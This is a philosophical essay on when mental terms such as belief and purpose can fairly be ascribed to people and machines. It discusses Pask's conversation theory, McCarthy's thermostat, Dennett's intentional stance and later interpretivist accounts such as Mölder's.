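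MacKay's argument also makes the distinction between watching and taking part more definite. Two scientists may know the same facts about Nora, but only the one who speaks to her has to consider how hearing them will affect her. Once Nora replies, that scientist also has to predict her own behaviour, a difficulty MacKay raised in 1962.

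## The human subject in a psychology experiment

A psychologist running an experiment on a person can rarely choose to say nothing, as MacKay's scientist could with Nora, because the person has to know what to do before the experiment can begin. Gordon Pask examined this situation in a 1969 paper, *The Meaning of Cybernetics in the Behavioural Sciences*. He wanted to extend the idea of a goal, which cybernetics had applied to thermostats and guided missiles, to systems that can accept a goal from someone and say what goal they are pursuing.

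### The purpose for a system and the purpose in it

The purpose for a system is what somebody wants it to do, while the purpose in a system is the goal the system itself pursues. With a guard dog, the two can differ. The owner's purpose for the dog is to protect the house, but the dog may bark because barking usually brings it a biscuit.

Pask called a system taciturn if the observer has to supply its goal, either by stipulating one or by inferring it from the system's behaviour. His example was an autopilot. Suppose an aircraft flies west at 100 knots while a 10-knot wind blows from the south. If the autopilot's goal is to keep the nose pointing west, the aircraft will drift ten nautical miles north every hour. If its goal is to follow a westward line over the ground, it will point the nose about six degrees south of west to cancel the drift. An observer can tell which goal the autopilot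 has by watching the flight and doesn't need to ask it.

A language-oriented system can accept goals from anyone who knows its language, and can state its own goals in the same language. The goal someone gives the system (the purpose for it) may differ from the system's own goal (the purpose in it). For example, someone may ask a friend to water the plants, and the friend may agree because they want an hour alone in the house.

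Pask gave a programmable computer as an example, but warned readers not to take it too literally. A sorting program shows why. A programmer who wants an alphabetical list of names gives the computer a series of comparisons and exchanges. If the programmer reverses one comparison by mistake, the computer will produce a list from Z to A just as reliably. The goal is in the programmer's mind, and the program contains only steps that are supposed to achieve it.

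In *Conversation Theory* (1976), Pask later required such a language to include real questions and commands, not just formal substitutes for them, and statements that refer to "I" and "you" as well as to objects. The language can consist of words, diagrams or operations on a piece of apparatus, and a computer can record the last two more easily than speech. By this standard, turning a knob to give an autopilot a new heading is not a conversation, because the knob only changes the value of a goal whose kind the designer has already fixed.

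### The contract

Suppose a psychologist asks a volunteer to press a key as soon as a lamp lights. Before the request, the volunteer could have been pursuing any number of goals, such as getting home in time for dinner. Once the volunteer agrees to the task, the two have what Pask called a contract. For the next half hour, the psychologist can describe the volunteer much as an engineer describes an autopilot, as a system whose goal is to keep the delay between the light and the key press short.

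In a reaction-time experiment, the psychologist's model describes a volunteer who is trying to react. This description is true only because the psychologist chose that goal and the volunteer took it on, and Pask held both responsible for it. If the volunteer gets bored and starts pressing the key at random, the results will not refute the psychologist's theory of reaction times, because they no longer come from someone who is trying to react. By contrast, an experimenter can get a rat to run through a maze by keeping it hungry and putting food at the end, without the rat agreeing to anything.

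In 1962 the American psychiatrist Martin Orne showed how much people will do under such a contract. He was looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches, and told them to keep working until he came back. Orne gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. He then told volunteers to tear each completed sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still went on for hours. Many said afterwards that they had thought the task was a test of endurance.

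Orne's volunteers accepted the goal of adding numbers as part of a wider goal of being useful to an experiment. An observer who saw only the additions would have described the volunteers as systems for adding digits and been baffled when they tore up the results. Orne learned about the wider goal by asking them.

The ideal psychology experiment is usually thought to isolate the person and control everything that reaches them. Pask argued that as an experiment comes closer to this ideal, the information it gives about conscious mental operations quickly falls to almost nothing. A conversation gives far more, although it interferes with what the person is doing and the psychologist can no longer claim to be an external observer.

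Suppose the lamp lights every five seconds. One volunteer watches the lamp, and another counts to five. Their average reaction times may be the same, so the psychologist asks how they did it. The question may give the first volunteer the idea of counting, and Pask accepted this kind of interference for the sake of conversation. But he underestimated what a psychologist can learn without talking. If the intervals become irregular, the volunteer who counts will start to press at the wrong moments, so the psychologist can tell the two strategies apart without asking. This works only for a strategy the psychologist has already thought of, whereas a volunteer may describe one the psychologist would never have considered.

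Pask reduced the interference by dividing the psychologist's job between a participant, who talks with the learner according to instructions, and an external observer, who writes the instructions beforehand and then only watches. The participant can be a human interviewer, but Pask often used a machine called CASTE (Course Assembly System and Tutorial Environment), because people found it hard to discuss a large subject, follow the instructions exactly and keep a full record at the same time.

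This arrangement removes part of the weakness that Clever Hans exposed, because Pask's observer judges an exchange between two others, whereas von Osten both worked with the horse and judged what it knew. The contract remains, since the learner has agreed to take part, usually to learn something, and the participant still influences what the learner says. Pask therefore accepted that the observer sees a conversation and never an "unfettered response". He thought an observer could estimate the size of the bias afterwards, at least with a machine like CASTE, but could not predict it.

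### "Is observed as language-oriented"

In the 1969 paper, Pask warned that "is language-oriented" is short for "is observed as language-oriented". The volunteer who agreed to press the key may visit a doctor the same afternoon, who taps below the knee and watches the leg jerk. The doctor is treating the volunteer as taciturn, since the reflex doesn't depend on the volunteer's agreement. Pask added that features of a system favour one way of observing it. People lend themselves to both, but an autopilot is easier to treat as taciturn, because a pilot changes its course by turning a knob and can't persuade it.

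One of Pask's learning tasks shows how much can depend on the observer. Students had to learn the "Spy Ring History", which described which spies communicated with which others in three imaginary countries at five dates from 1880 to 1900. They could also work out a sixth network, for 1905, from the pattern of the first five. The material contained almost nothing beyond these connections, so the students had to supply any further meaning themselves. Some treated it as an object and drew the networks as graphs or constructed something like a machine that would generate the messages. Others turned it into a story, with the spies or even whole countries as characters they called "he" or "she".

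The story may well have helped these students to remember the connections, but it didn't give the spies beliefs, just as Fiona's remarks didn't make her golf club afraid. If "is observed as" meant only that somebody looks at a system in a certain way, the phrase would describe only the observer.

A system's features can favour one kind of observation over another. Sugar in a dry tin is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Similarly, the volunteer could accept and state goals before the psychologist came into the room, and an observer who talks with the volunteer discovers this ability rather than creating it. On this reading, Pask was right that we need to take part to observe a system as language-oriented, but whether the attempt would succeed depends largely on the system.

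### Goals that nobody has settled

The volunteer's goal was clear, but many human goals are not. Someone who asks an architect for a house that "feels right" may be unable to say what would satisfy them. They find out by looking at sketches, and the sketches partly shape what they come to want. Pask called such goals underspecified.

The architect can ask the client what they want, but the client cannot yet answer. This differs from forecasting the price of bread, where the forecaster did not know which variables to measure. MacKay's scientist would not necessarily do better than the architect, because if the client's wishes depend on what the architect draws, the client's brain today does not contain a finished design.

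According to Pask, an observer can describe such a case in two ways. One is to keep the ordinary boundaries of a person and accept that the client's goal is unclear. The other is to insist on clear goals, which makes the boundaries of the person unclear. The client then contains two participants, one who wants plenty of daylight and one who wants privacy. If the architect suggested the daylight and now argues for it too, the participant who wants daylight spans both the client and the architect.

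Pask turned this choice into a distinction between two kinds of individual. A mechanical individual, or M-individual, is a brain or machine that an observer identifies by its location. A psychological individual, or P-individual, is a coherent set of concepts and beliefs that sustains itself, whichever brain or machine carries it. When someone argues with themselves, their brain may carry two P-individuals, and when a group learns together, its members may carry a single P-individual between them. Pask also counted a conversation as a P-individual made up of other P-individuals.

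Pask extended the idea to what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called "research programmes", schools of scientific thought that hold together for years, often without immediate regard to the facts. He proposed that a research programme is a P-individual, carried by a society of scientists and their instruments and other technology. He admitted that he could neither prove nor disprove this, and that he found parts of the argument strange. If he was right, an artefact could help to carry a set of beliefs without having any of its own, as a telescope does in astronomy.

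One advantage Pask claimed for P-individuals is that they avoid "pseudo questions" about a concept, such as "which brain does it belong to?" But whether an artefact thinks is a question of just this kind. When a student and a teaching machine solve a problem together, we want to know whether the machine understood it, the student did, or neither could have managed alone. Often we can find out by separating them. Pask himself predicted that a concept someone has understood will survive fairly well when they use it in a different setting. If the student can still explain the solution a week later without the machine, we have good reason to say the concept belongs to the student.

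### Understanding and consciousness in conversation theory

Pask's conversation theory describes how participants come to understand something together. In this theory, a concept is a procedure that someone can carry out, and a memory is a procedure that rebuilds the concept so that it lasts. An observer cannot see either procedure inside a single brain. But if two participants have to carry out parts of the process between them, the observer can see those parts in what they say and do.

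Pask counted a topic as understood only when the learner could both explain it and derive it from something else they knew. For example, a learner might be asked about a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 6 and 4 centimetres long. A learner who says that its area is 12 square centimetres has used the concept. One who says that you multiply the shorter sides and halve the result has explained it. One who points out that two such triangles make a rectangle, so each has half the rectangle's area, has derived it. Learners could also explain and derive a topic without words, for example by building a working model.

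Demanding a derivation makes the standard much higher, since a pocket calculator can give the answer 12 and a recording can repeat the rule. But a theorem-proving program can also derive the rule. Pask's standard is a good way to tell whether a person has understood a lesson because we already assume that a person has a mind, but whether an artefact has one is the question in dispute.

The theory also describes how information passes between the participants. Brains, unlike the parts of a computer, have no common clock to synchronise them. Pask adopted the computer scientist Carl Adam Petri's idea that information passes between two such systems only when they synchronise for a while. In a conversation, this happens when both participants attend to the same topic.

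In his 1979 paper "Consciousness", Pask applied this idea to being conscious. On his account, a participant is conscious of a topic with another participant, in keeping with the word's Latin roots, which mean "knowing with". The other participant may be a second point of view in the same brain, so people can be conscious when they are alone.

Synchronising cannot be enough for consciousness, since two fax machines do it at the start of every call. Pask's theory excludes them because they do not maintain their own concepts, as P-individuals do. The theory therefore relies on our ability to recognise a P-individual, and does not explain how a self-maintaining set of procedures comes to have experiences. It also suits some experiences better than others. Someone weighing up a plan may well go back and forth between two points of view, but having a toothache does not seem to require two.

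### When a conversation is only apparent

Glanville describes a conversation in Pask's sense. One participant puts an idea into words. The other forms their own understanding of it and puts that into words, and the first compares the reply with what they meant. If the reply does not match, the participants try again or agree to disagree. Glanville stresses that the reply must use different words, because someone who repeats the original words may only be imitating.

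Glanville's example of a device that fails is Eliza, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Eliza searched a typed sentence for certain patterns, made substitutions such as "your" for "my", and put the remainder into a stock question. If a person typed "I am unhappy with my job", the reply might be "How long have you been unhappy with your job?" Glanville compares people's delight at such replies with the way an audience reads feelings into a performing seal.

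Different words are not a sufficient test either, because a program could replace each word with a synonym and understand no more than Eliza did. Glanville's other requirements are harder to fake. Each participant has to remember what they meant while they listen to the reply. They also have to be able to leave the topic to discuss a misunderstanding when there is one. Glanville thought this discussion takes place on a separate level of the conversation, while Pask thought it takes place within the conversation itself. If someone told Eliza that it had missed the point, it would treat the complaint as another sentence to turn into a question.

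A more difficult case is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970 to move simulated blocks in response to typed English. When a user asked why it had moved a block, SHRDLU named the goal the move served, such as clearing a space, and further questions led back to the user's original request. These answers were correct because the program kept a record of the goals that had directed its moves. SHRDLU could also ask what a user meant when a sentence was ambiguous. It accepted goals and stated them in a language, so it passes the 1969 test far better than an ordinary program of the time, but few people would conclude that it had a mind.

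Before an experiment starts, the volunteer and the psychologist discuss the task and the contract in ordinary language, which Pask distinguished from the language they will use within the task. The volunteer can ask what the experiment is for, refuse to take part, or agree on condition that it ends by five. SHRDLU seems to have lacked this ability. It could discuss only its blocks and what it had done with them, so it could not bargain over whether to move them. Present-day chatbots can discuss and decline a request, so an observer can no longer rule out thinking in all artefacts because none can do this.

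A volunteer who agrees to spend half an hour in the laboratory also gives up whatever else they wanted to do in that time. We say they accepted the psychologist's goal partly because they already had goals and had to make room for this one. An artefact could use all the words of a negotiation without having any goals of its own that compete with the new one, and then the negotiation would be only apparent. To find out, an observer would have to see whether the interests it mentions affect its behaviour in other situations, for example when nobody has asked about them and when pursuing them means giving something up.

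Language makes such interests much easier to discover, but a creature can have them without it. A rat will cross an unpleasant part of the maze to reach food when it is hungry, and it gives up sooner when it has just eaten. This is good evidence that the rat wants the food, even though it could not have agreed to the experiment.

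## Mental terms for a fully understood machine, the thermostat

A household thermostat fails both conditions from British cybernetics. The temperature, the setting and the position of a switch describe everything relevant about it, and an observer can learn what it will do without participating in any activity with it. If a thermostat has beliefs, neither condition is necessary for belief.

Donald MacKay never said where the thermostat belongs in Gordon Barnes's series of ever simpler machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the American computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that it is legitimate to say a thermostat has beliefs. He admitted that he made this claim partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy.

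### When a mental term is legitimate and when it is useful

McCarthy called an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person. He called it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair it. A legitimate ascription can still be false. Even if "believes" means the same for a thermostat as for a person, we may be wrong about what the thermostat believes.

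He also ascribed mental qualities separately. A machine might have beliefs but no beliefs about its own beliefs, or goals but no sense of humour. So he did not claim that a thermostat thinks, and his example bears more directly on "believes" and "wants" than on "thinks".

Someone with a program's complete listing could in principle work out everything it will do without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy gave several reasons for mentioning them anyway. The program's present state is usually hard to observe, and a full simulation of it and its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. A statement about beliefs can also cover more cases than any finite number of simulations. Such a statement may be close to what the designer had in mind, which makes faults easier to find.

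His best example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. Suppose a user complains that the system won't run their program. The explanation may be that the system believes the user has just had a turn, that the user's quota has run out, or that the program needs something unavailable. Maintainers can often test these explanations while knowing little about the system's inner workings.

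The heating in McCarthy's own house gives weaker support for using mental terms. When it grew too hot upstairs, he asked whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or another mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither did, because the fault was a stuck valve that kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. Mental terms had helped him list possible faults, but a plumber could describe the actual fault without them.

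### Beliefs as part of an approximate theory

When we look closely at a machine, we find only switches and currents, and beliefs seem to disappear. McCarthy answered that some concepts have meaning only within an approximate theory, which describes the world with a few quantities and ignores the rest.

McCarthy gave the example of two ski instructors whose pupil has fallen. One says the pupil would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other blames the way he placed his weight. They watch a film and agree that the first was right. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing, which treats a skier as a stick figure with joints, as McCarthy put it in his notes for a talk, *Ascribing mental qualities* (1987). Their theory lets them change the bend of the knees and leave everything else as it was. In reality, a pupil who bent his knees might also have been less frightened and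 taken a different line down the slope.

Suppose a theory says that u is 3 when x, y and z are all 1, and that u is 5 when x is 2 and the others are still 1. Within the theory, u would be 5 if x were 2. But if changing x in the real world also changed y, u might not be 5.

McCarthy similarly proposed that a machine's action is deliberate if the machine would have acted differently had its intentions been different. To judge this, we need a theory in which we can change the intention alone. The circuits may contain no separate part that corresponds to the intention, so the concept "may seem to vanish if examined too closely". This does not make it an illusion, any more than a study of muscle fibres would show that people do not bend their knees.

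We still have to decide whether to accept the theory as a whole. The instructors can settle their dispute because they already share a theory of skiing, but people who disagree about thermostats do not share a theory that ascribes beliefs to these devices.

### The thermostat's three possible beliefs

McCarthy therefore needed a way to judge one ascription of beliefs against another. For a single machine whose structure we know, we can list which physical states count as which beliefs. He thought no such list or formula could cover all machines, so he proposed a second-order definition, which gives criteria for judging a proposed list without specifying what any machine believes.

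A good list of a machine's beliefs is mostly consistent and includes their obvious consequences. The beliefs change sensibly over time, usually through observation or reasoning. The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals, and what it says matches what it believes unless it has a reason to lie. The list includes no more beliefs than are needed to explain the machine's behaviour, so stones, whose behaviour can be explained without beliefs, are given none.

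His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and changes nothing in between. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, so it turns the heat on. The table compares his list with two others.

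| Proposed list | What the thermostat believes at 18 degrees | How the list fares |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's | The room is too cold | It passes, because the belief comes from the sensor and heating serves the goal |
| Reversed | The room is too hot | It fails, because heating would defeat the goal |
| Enlarged | The room is too cold, and Napoleon lost at Waterloo | It fails, because the second belief explains nothing |

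McCarthy ascribed nothing else to the thermostat, including any opinion about whether the heat is on or any belief about its own beliefs. Nor did he think it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence we use to state its belief belongs to our language. He also mentioned an alternative list, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, but could not say which list was better. He proposed counting only the beliefs that all reasonably good lists share.

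He expected good lists to agree closely, and compared them to solutions of a cryptogram. A codebreaker who finds a cipher that turns a string of letters into sensible text cannot prove it is the only one, but a second almost never turns up unless the message is very short.

The comparison supports ascribing beliefs to people much better than to thermostats. A thermostat's behaviour is like a very short message. It fits "The room is too cold" and "The sensor is too cold" equally well, and perhaps "The people here would like some heat". If all these interpretations are reasonably good, there may be no belief common to them.

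### What this leaves of the first condition

According to McCarthy, ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward when we know a machine's structure, and most useful when we know very little about it. We can check each belief we ascribe to a thermostat against a physical state, but we can understand the thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. We cannot check a person's beliefs this way, yet we need them to understand the person. Not knowing how a system works is therefore a reason to use mental terms, but it does not make them legitimate.

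Mental terms can be useful even when a system is not underspecified in Gordon Pask's sense. The maintainers of the time-sharing system have a listing that names every variable. They lack the time to work through it and cannot see the system's present state, but unlike the person forecasting the price of bread, they know what to measure.

McCarthy took this further with an imaginary world based on John Conway's Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three are. Some patterns of cells can work as computers and copy themselves. McCarthy imagined such patterns as robots that know their world's rule and starting arrangement, so that world is fully specified.

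The robots still could not calculate what the others would do next, because a simulation of their world runs more slowly than the world itself. No quicker method could work for every arrangement, because a robot could use it to predict its own next move and then do something else, much as Nora defied the forecasts she heard. McCarthy concluded, without claiming to prove it, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others.

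Pask had told Allen Newell that observers need to become participants only because they are not almighty. The robots need mental terms simply because calculation takes time. An observer who could calculate at unlimited speed could do without the terms, but that doesn't settle whether the observer would miss anything.

### Three ways to predict a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that it would. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, begins with three strategies for predicting what something will do.

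Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics, while someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a chip, but they would need physics to predict what it would do when full of liquid helium.

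Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further its goals. For example, they would predict that a chess computer will not take your knight if it sees that it would then lose a rook.

Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, stress that for Dennett the choice between the stances is practical. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether a chess computer is really an agent. If it starts to make absurd moves, its opponent can reason from its design instead, or from its physics if a part has failed.

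Dennett then made the much stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. For him, believing something just is being predictable in this way. He contrasted the strategy with astrology, which also offers predictions about people but does not work.

The intentional strategy works on too many things. Dennett's examples include clams, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. We can already predict the thermostat's behaviour from its design, so ascribing a belief to it adds nothing to the prediction.

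Successful prediction also leaves open which beliefs a system has. McCarthy complained that Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) credited chess programs with too much. He thought those programs had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and that this explained many of their weaknesses.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested a further requirement, that an explanation in mental terms should unify cases that no single physical explanation covers. An animal may look for food by digging, climbing or following a smell. No single chemical explanation covers just these cases, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it" does. A single mechanism explains every closing of a thermostat's switch, so attributing beliefs to the thermostat does not unify any cases that the mechanical explanation treats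 separately.

McCarthy's answer to part of this was that thermostats may contain mercury, a strip of two metals or an electronic sensor, and the same three beliefs fit them all. But a description of their design, "it closes a switch when the temperature falls below the setting", also fits them all. Bennett's requirement excludes thermostats better than underspecification does, because it does not depend on anyone's ignorance. A scientist who understood every mechanism behind an animal's search for food would still find several of them.

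### Whether the patterns are real

One could accept all this and still hold that beliefs exist only from the predictor's point of view. Vermaas and colleagues report a related criticism by Lynne Rudder Baker. She argues that on Dennett's account an agent is rational only from the intentional stance, yet he often wrote as if it were rational whatever anyone thought of it.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered with pictures of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. He made each one by printing five black bars and adding random error, in one case so much that nobody can see the bars. Listing every dot in such a picture takes 900 binary digits. Dennett held that a picture contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than that list, whether or not anyone has thought of the description.

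Suppose it takes 60 digits to describe the bars, and nine dots are wrong. Ten digits can identify any one of 900 dots, so the errors take 90 digits and the whole description takes 150. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing each error separately would take 2,250 digits, but a more compact code can record them in about 730. The whole description then takes about 790 digits, so the pattern is faint but still real. If chance has reversed half of the dots, no code will help, and the pattern no longer exists.

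Dennett applied the same idea to an imagined Martian observer who can predict everything on Earth from physics. The Martian watches a woman answer the telephone in her kitchen. A human who overhears that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and will buy wine on the way, can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by following countless particles, and is amazed by the human's success. The husband could have taken a different road or bought a different wine and still arrived with a bottle. The Martian can calculate each of these possible histories but misses what they have in common.

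This is a good answer to the worry that complete physical knowledge would show beliefs to be a convenient fiction. It also supports the earlier point from Pask's example of individuality, that two mechanisms may do the same job whether or not anyone notices. But by the same test, the regular behaviour of a thermostat or a tide is a real pattern too, so the test does not distinguish beliefs from other real patterns. Wallace (2024), who applies the idea to physics, likewise argues that real patterns give only part of the answer to what exists at different scales.

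Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points but help us explain how things move. He contrasted these with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. That point is equally well defined, but nobody has any use for it. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs beliefs to study thermostats, which suggests that a thermostat's beliefs are more like the point defined by the lost socks than like a centre of gravity.

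### Predicting and taking part

Dennett's observer does not need to interact with a system to predict its behaviour. The observer asks what a rational agent would do, whereas Pask's elephant trainer predicted the animal by imagining being in its place, as part of what Pask called the E relation. If beliefs are patterns that exist whether or not anyone describes them, a system can have them without anyone interacting with it.

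Dennett argued that if we could not predict one another, we could have no shared projects or relationships. The philosopher R. A. Sharpe objected, using examples from Proust, that prediction is not what matters most in our interest in people. Dennett agreed that people are interesting because they are unpredictable, but only against a background of routine. Even in chess, he said, someone using the intentional stance can usually rule out nine legal moves in ten. If a player has thirty legal moves, that leaves three likely ones, so there is still plenty of room for surprise.

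McCarthy, like Pask, connected interaction with mental terms, but in the opposite direction. A program that plans trips would have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents to get information from them. On his view, interacting with others gives the program a reason to ascribe knowledge to them, but they have that knowledge whether or not it interacts with them.

Interaction may still change which mental states there are to ascribe. Dennett imagined someone who orders baked beans and hears the reply, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer had no number in mind. But Dennett pointed out that once people have said exactly what they want, they acquire an interest in getting exactly that. Someone who only watched the customer could not have discovered a wish for two hundred beans, because the customer had no such wish until someone asked. Pask's architect and client were in a similar position. So someone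 who talks with a creature capable of speech may help to create some of its more exact beliefs and desires, although it can have others that nobody has asked about.

### Malcolm's argument that mechanism leaves no room for purposes

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, the American philosopher Norman Malcolm (1968) argued that a complete mechanical explanation excludes a mental one. If he was right, neither a fully understood machine nor a fully understood person can have purposes.

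Malcolm's example is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto the roof. Malcolm supposed that neurologists could explain every movement of the man's body by earlier states of his nerves, without mentioning the hat. If those states were sufficient, he reasoned, the man would have climbed in exactly the same way even if he had not wanted his hat, so his wanting it would explain nothing. He added that a purpose that never affects what anyone does is not a purpose, so if such a theory is true of everyone, nobody has purposes, intentions or beliefs.

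Malcolm thought that neurologists could not refute the principles behind our everyday explanations. If a man wants his hat, believes he must climb to get it, and nothing stands in his way, he will climb, because that is part of what "want" means. Neurologists could only show that the principle applies to nobody. But anyone who asserted this would contradict it, because asserting something is an intentional act. He accepted that this paradox does not prove the theory false.

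The claim that the man would have climbed even if he had not wanted his hat is doubtful. Without the desire, his nerves would presumably have been in a different state, and he might well have stayed on the ground. Malcolm considered three versions of this reply. If the intention is the nerve state, he thought, we would have to look for its location in the brain, which makes no sense. If the two merely occur together as a matter of fact, the nerve state that makes people climb could always have occurred with an intention not to climb, which is absurd. If the intention is nothing more than the man's behaviour, including the climbing, a man who stops at the foot of the ladder for fear of looking ridiculous never intended to climb, and any list of exceptions for such cases would have to mention fears and desires again.

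McCarthy's second-order definition avoids all these problems, although he did not offer it as a reply to Malcolm. It does not require a belief or an intention to have a location. It applies to beliefs and goals together, so a man may intend to climb but hold back because he wants something else. It also rules out a nerve state that always makes people climb when they intend not to, because a list on which people regularly do the opposite of what they intend fails the criterion that they act to achieve their goals. The definition therefore includes the link between wanting and doing, and scientists can find out which physical states fit it.

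Malcolm also imagined a boy who runs after a ball while a technician controls his nerves. We should indeed stop saying that this boy runs in order to get the ball, because he would run the same way if it bounced to the left. But an ordinary boy would turn left to follow it, because light from the ball affects his nerves. Both boys' movements have a complete mechanical explanation, but only the ordinary boy is chasing the ball.

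In a postscript, Malcolm considered whether the two kinds of explanation could exist together and wrote, "I do not believe I have really proved this to be impossible." His argument therefore gives the first condition little support.

### Searle's objection and von Foerster's complaint

The philosopher John Searle replied to McCarthy in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He asked what it would take for a thermostat, a piece of metal on the wall, to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. In Searle's view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory on which both have beliefs fails to explain the difference between them.

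Searle took it as given that thermostats have no beliefs, whereas McCarthy was willing to reject common opinion in favour of a good theory. Zoologists did this when they decided that whales are not fish, and their decision explained a great deal about whales. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is harder to justify in this way because it explains almost nothing about the thermostat.

The ascription is also doubtful by McCarthy's own standard of legitimacy, because it does not seem to express the same information about a thermostat as it does about a person. If we hear that a person believes the room is too cold, we expect them to put on a jumper, shut the window or complain, and to reconsider if we tell them the thermometer is broken. If we hear the same about a thermostat, we can expect only that it will turn on the heating.

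Dennett accepted that the thermostat's link to the world is very limited, since the same controller could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He imagined giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, and some knowledge of geography. As the additions accumulate, fewer alternative interpretations of the device fit, just as a longer cryptogram is easier to solve. This suggests that Searle was right about the thermostat but drew too broad a lesson from it. Someone who built the richer device might understand it completely, and we would still have better grounds for saying that it had beliefs than we have for the thermostat.

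Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetician at the University of Illinois, worried about a different danger. In his 1970 essay "Thoughts and Notes on Cognition", he complained that people had given mental names to the functions of machines and then come to take the names literally. A computer's "memory", for example, returns exactly what someone put into it, while a person who remembers a holiday partly reconstructs it, often with mistakes. Psychologists who took the computer's "memory" literally might look for a similar store in the brain and misunderstand how people remember.

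McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, conceded that anthropomorphism "has often led to intellectual disaster", but he defended remarks such as a customer's complaint that the bank's computer thinks they are overdrawn because it does not yet know about yesterday's deposit. If the customer is right, the problem will disappear when the bank records the deposit, and the customer can check whether it does. Calling a component a "memory" does not give such a definite prediction. Von Foerster's objection is therefore stronger against names like this than against beliefs ascribed to explain a particular event.

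### Having a mental state as being properly interpretable

In *Précis of Mind Ascribed*, the philosopher Bruno Mölder (2017) summarises his ascription theory, which holds that having a mental state consists in that state's being canonically ascribable. He holds that there is no further fact behind a correct ascription. A canonical ascription fits the evidence of someone's behaviour, surroundings, background and other mental states as well as it can, and would not need revision if somebody made it.

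Suppose a man pours some cereal, opens the fridge and looks puzzled. "He believed there was milk" fits what he did and the fact that he bought a carton yesterday. If it turns out that he finished the carton an hour ago and is acting puzzled to amuse his daughter, the ascription needs revision, and he never had the belief.

The theory requires that an observer could ascribe the state, but no observer needs to be present or to have ascribed it. This avoids the regress that arose when Pask replaced the observer with a mechanism, and each ascription of a concept seemed to need another participant to make it true.

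It also doesn't matter how well anyone understands the mechanism. Mölder (2017), in *Mind Re-ascribed*, borrows a comparison from Dennett between dust and gold. Scientists discovered what gold is, but dust has no hidden nature to discover. Mölder thinks beliefs are like dust in this respect, so opening up a machine could not reveal a hidden essence of belief.

Mölder's answer to Malcolm relies on a distinction between what directly causes a result and what is relevant to explaining it. When a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling, particular molecules break the glass, but others would have broken it if those had missed. The boiling is relevant because it ensures that some molecules will break the glass. Mölder argues that, similarly, mentioning a man's desire implies that something in his brain is producing his movements, without saying what.

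Slors (2017), in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, worries that readers will take interpretivism to mean that we only treat one another as if we had minds. He proposes that an ascription means no more than the predictions that go with it. To say that John believes Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands is to say that he would answer "Amsterdam" if asked, point to it on a map, and so on. The interpreter does not decide whether John would do these things. Mölder replies that the predictions vary with John's other beliefs and moods, so the same sentence would mean different things on different occasions. The reply is fair, but Slors's proposal makes it easy to state the difference between John and a thermostat, since far fewer such predictions are true of the thermostat.

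Any theory of this kind also has to allow for mistaken ascriptions. Jackman, in *Interpretivism and "Canonical" Ascriptions*, points out that having a mental state must differ from merely seeming to someone to have it. Mölder rejects defining the correct ascription as the one that an ideal interpreter with all the evidence would make, because people could then ascribe mental states correctly only by luck.

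The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Mind Ascribed* makes a more basic criticism of Mölder's denial that mental properties belong to the world in the robust way that some physical ones do. The reviewer argues that his objections to treating them as robust would count equally against many properties in biology and chemistry. Mitochondria differ in physical make-up, for example, but nobody concludes that being a mitochondrion is a matter of interpretation. If beliefs are like mitochondria in this respect, scientists might discover that a device that seems to have beliefs does not, or the reverse.

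Mölder does not extend his theory to what an experience is like, which he thinks depends on processes in the brain and not on what anyone can ascribe. Even if we could properly ascribe a belief about the temperature to a thermostat, it would not follow that the thermostat feels the cold.

Because the theory relies on the ordinary use of mental words, its implications for thermostats depend partly on which remarks people would stand by. Someone may say that the thermostat thinks the room is warm because there is a lamp next to it, then take the remark back when a friend asks whether they mean it. If most people would do the same, the ascription needs revision and is not canonical. Experiments could test this, and psychologists have run similar ones with robots.

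## Robots watched and handled by ordinary people

People often describe moving things in mental terms without prompting. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a rectangle with an opening like a door. When asked what happened, all but one of the viewers described the shapes as living things.

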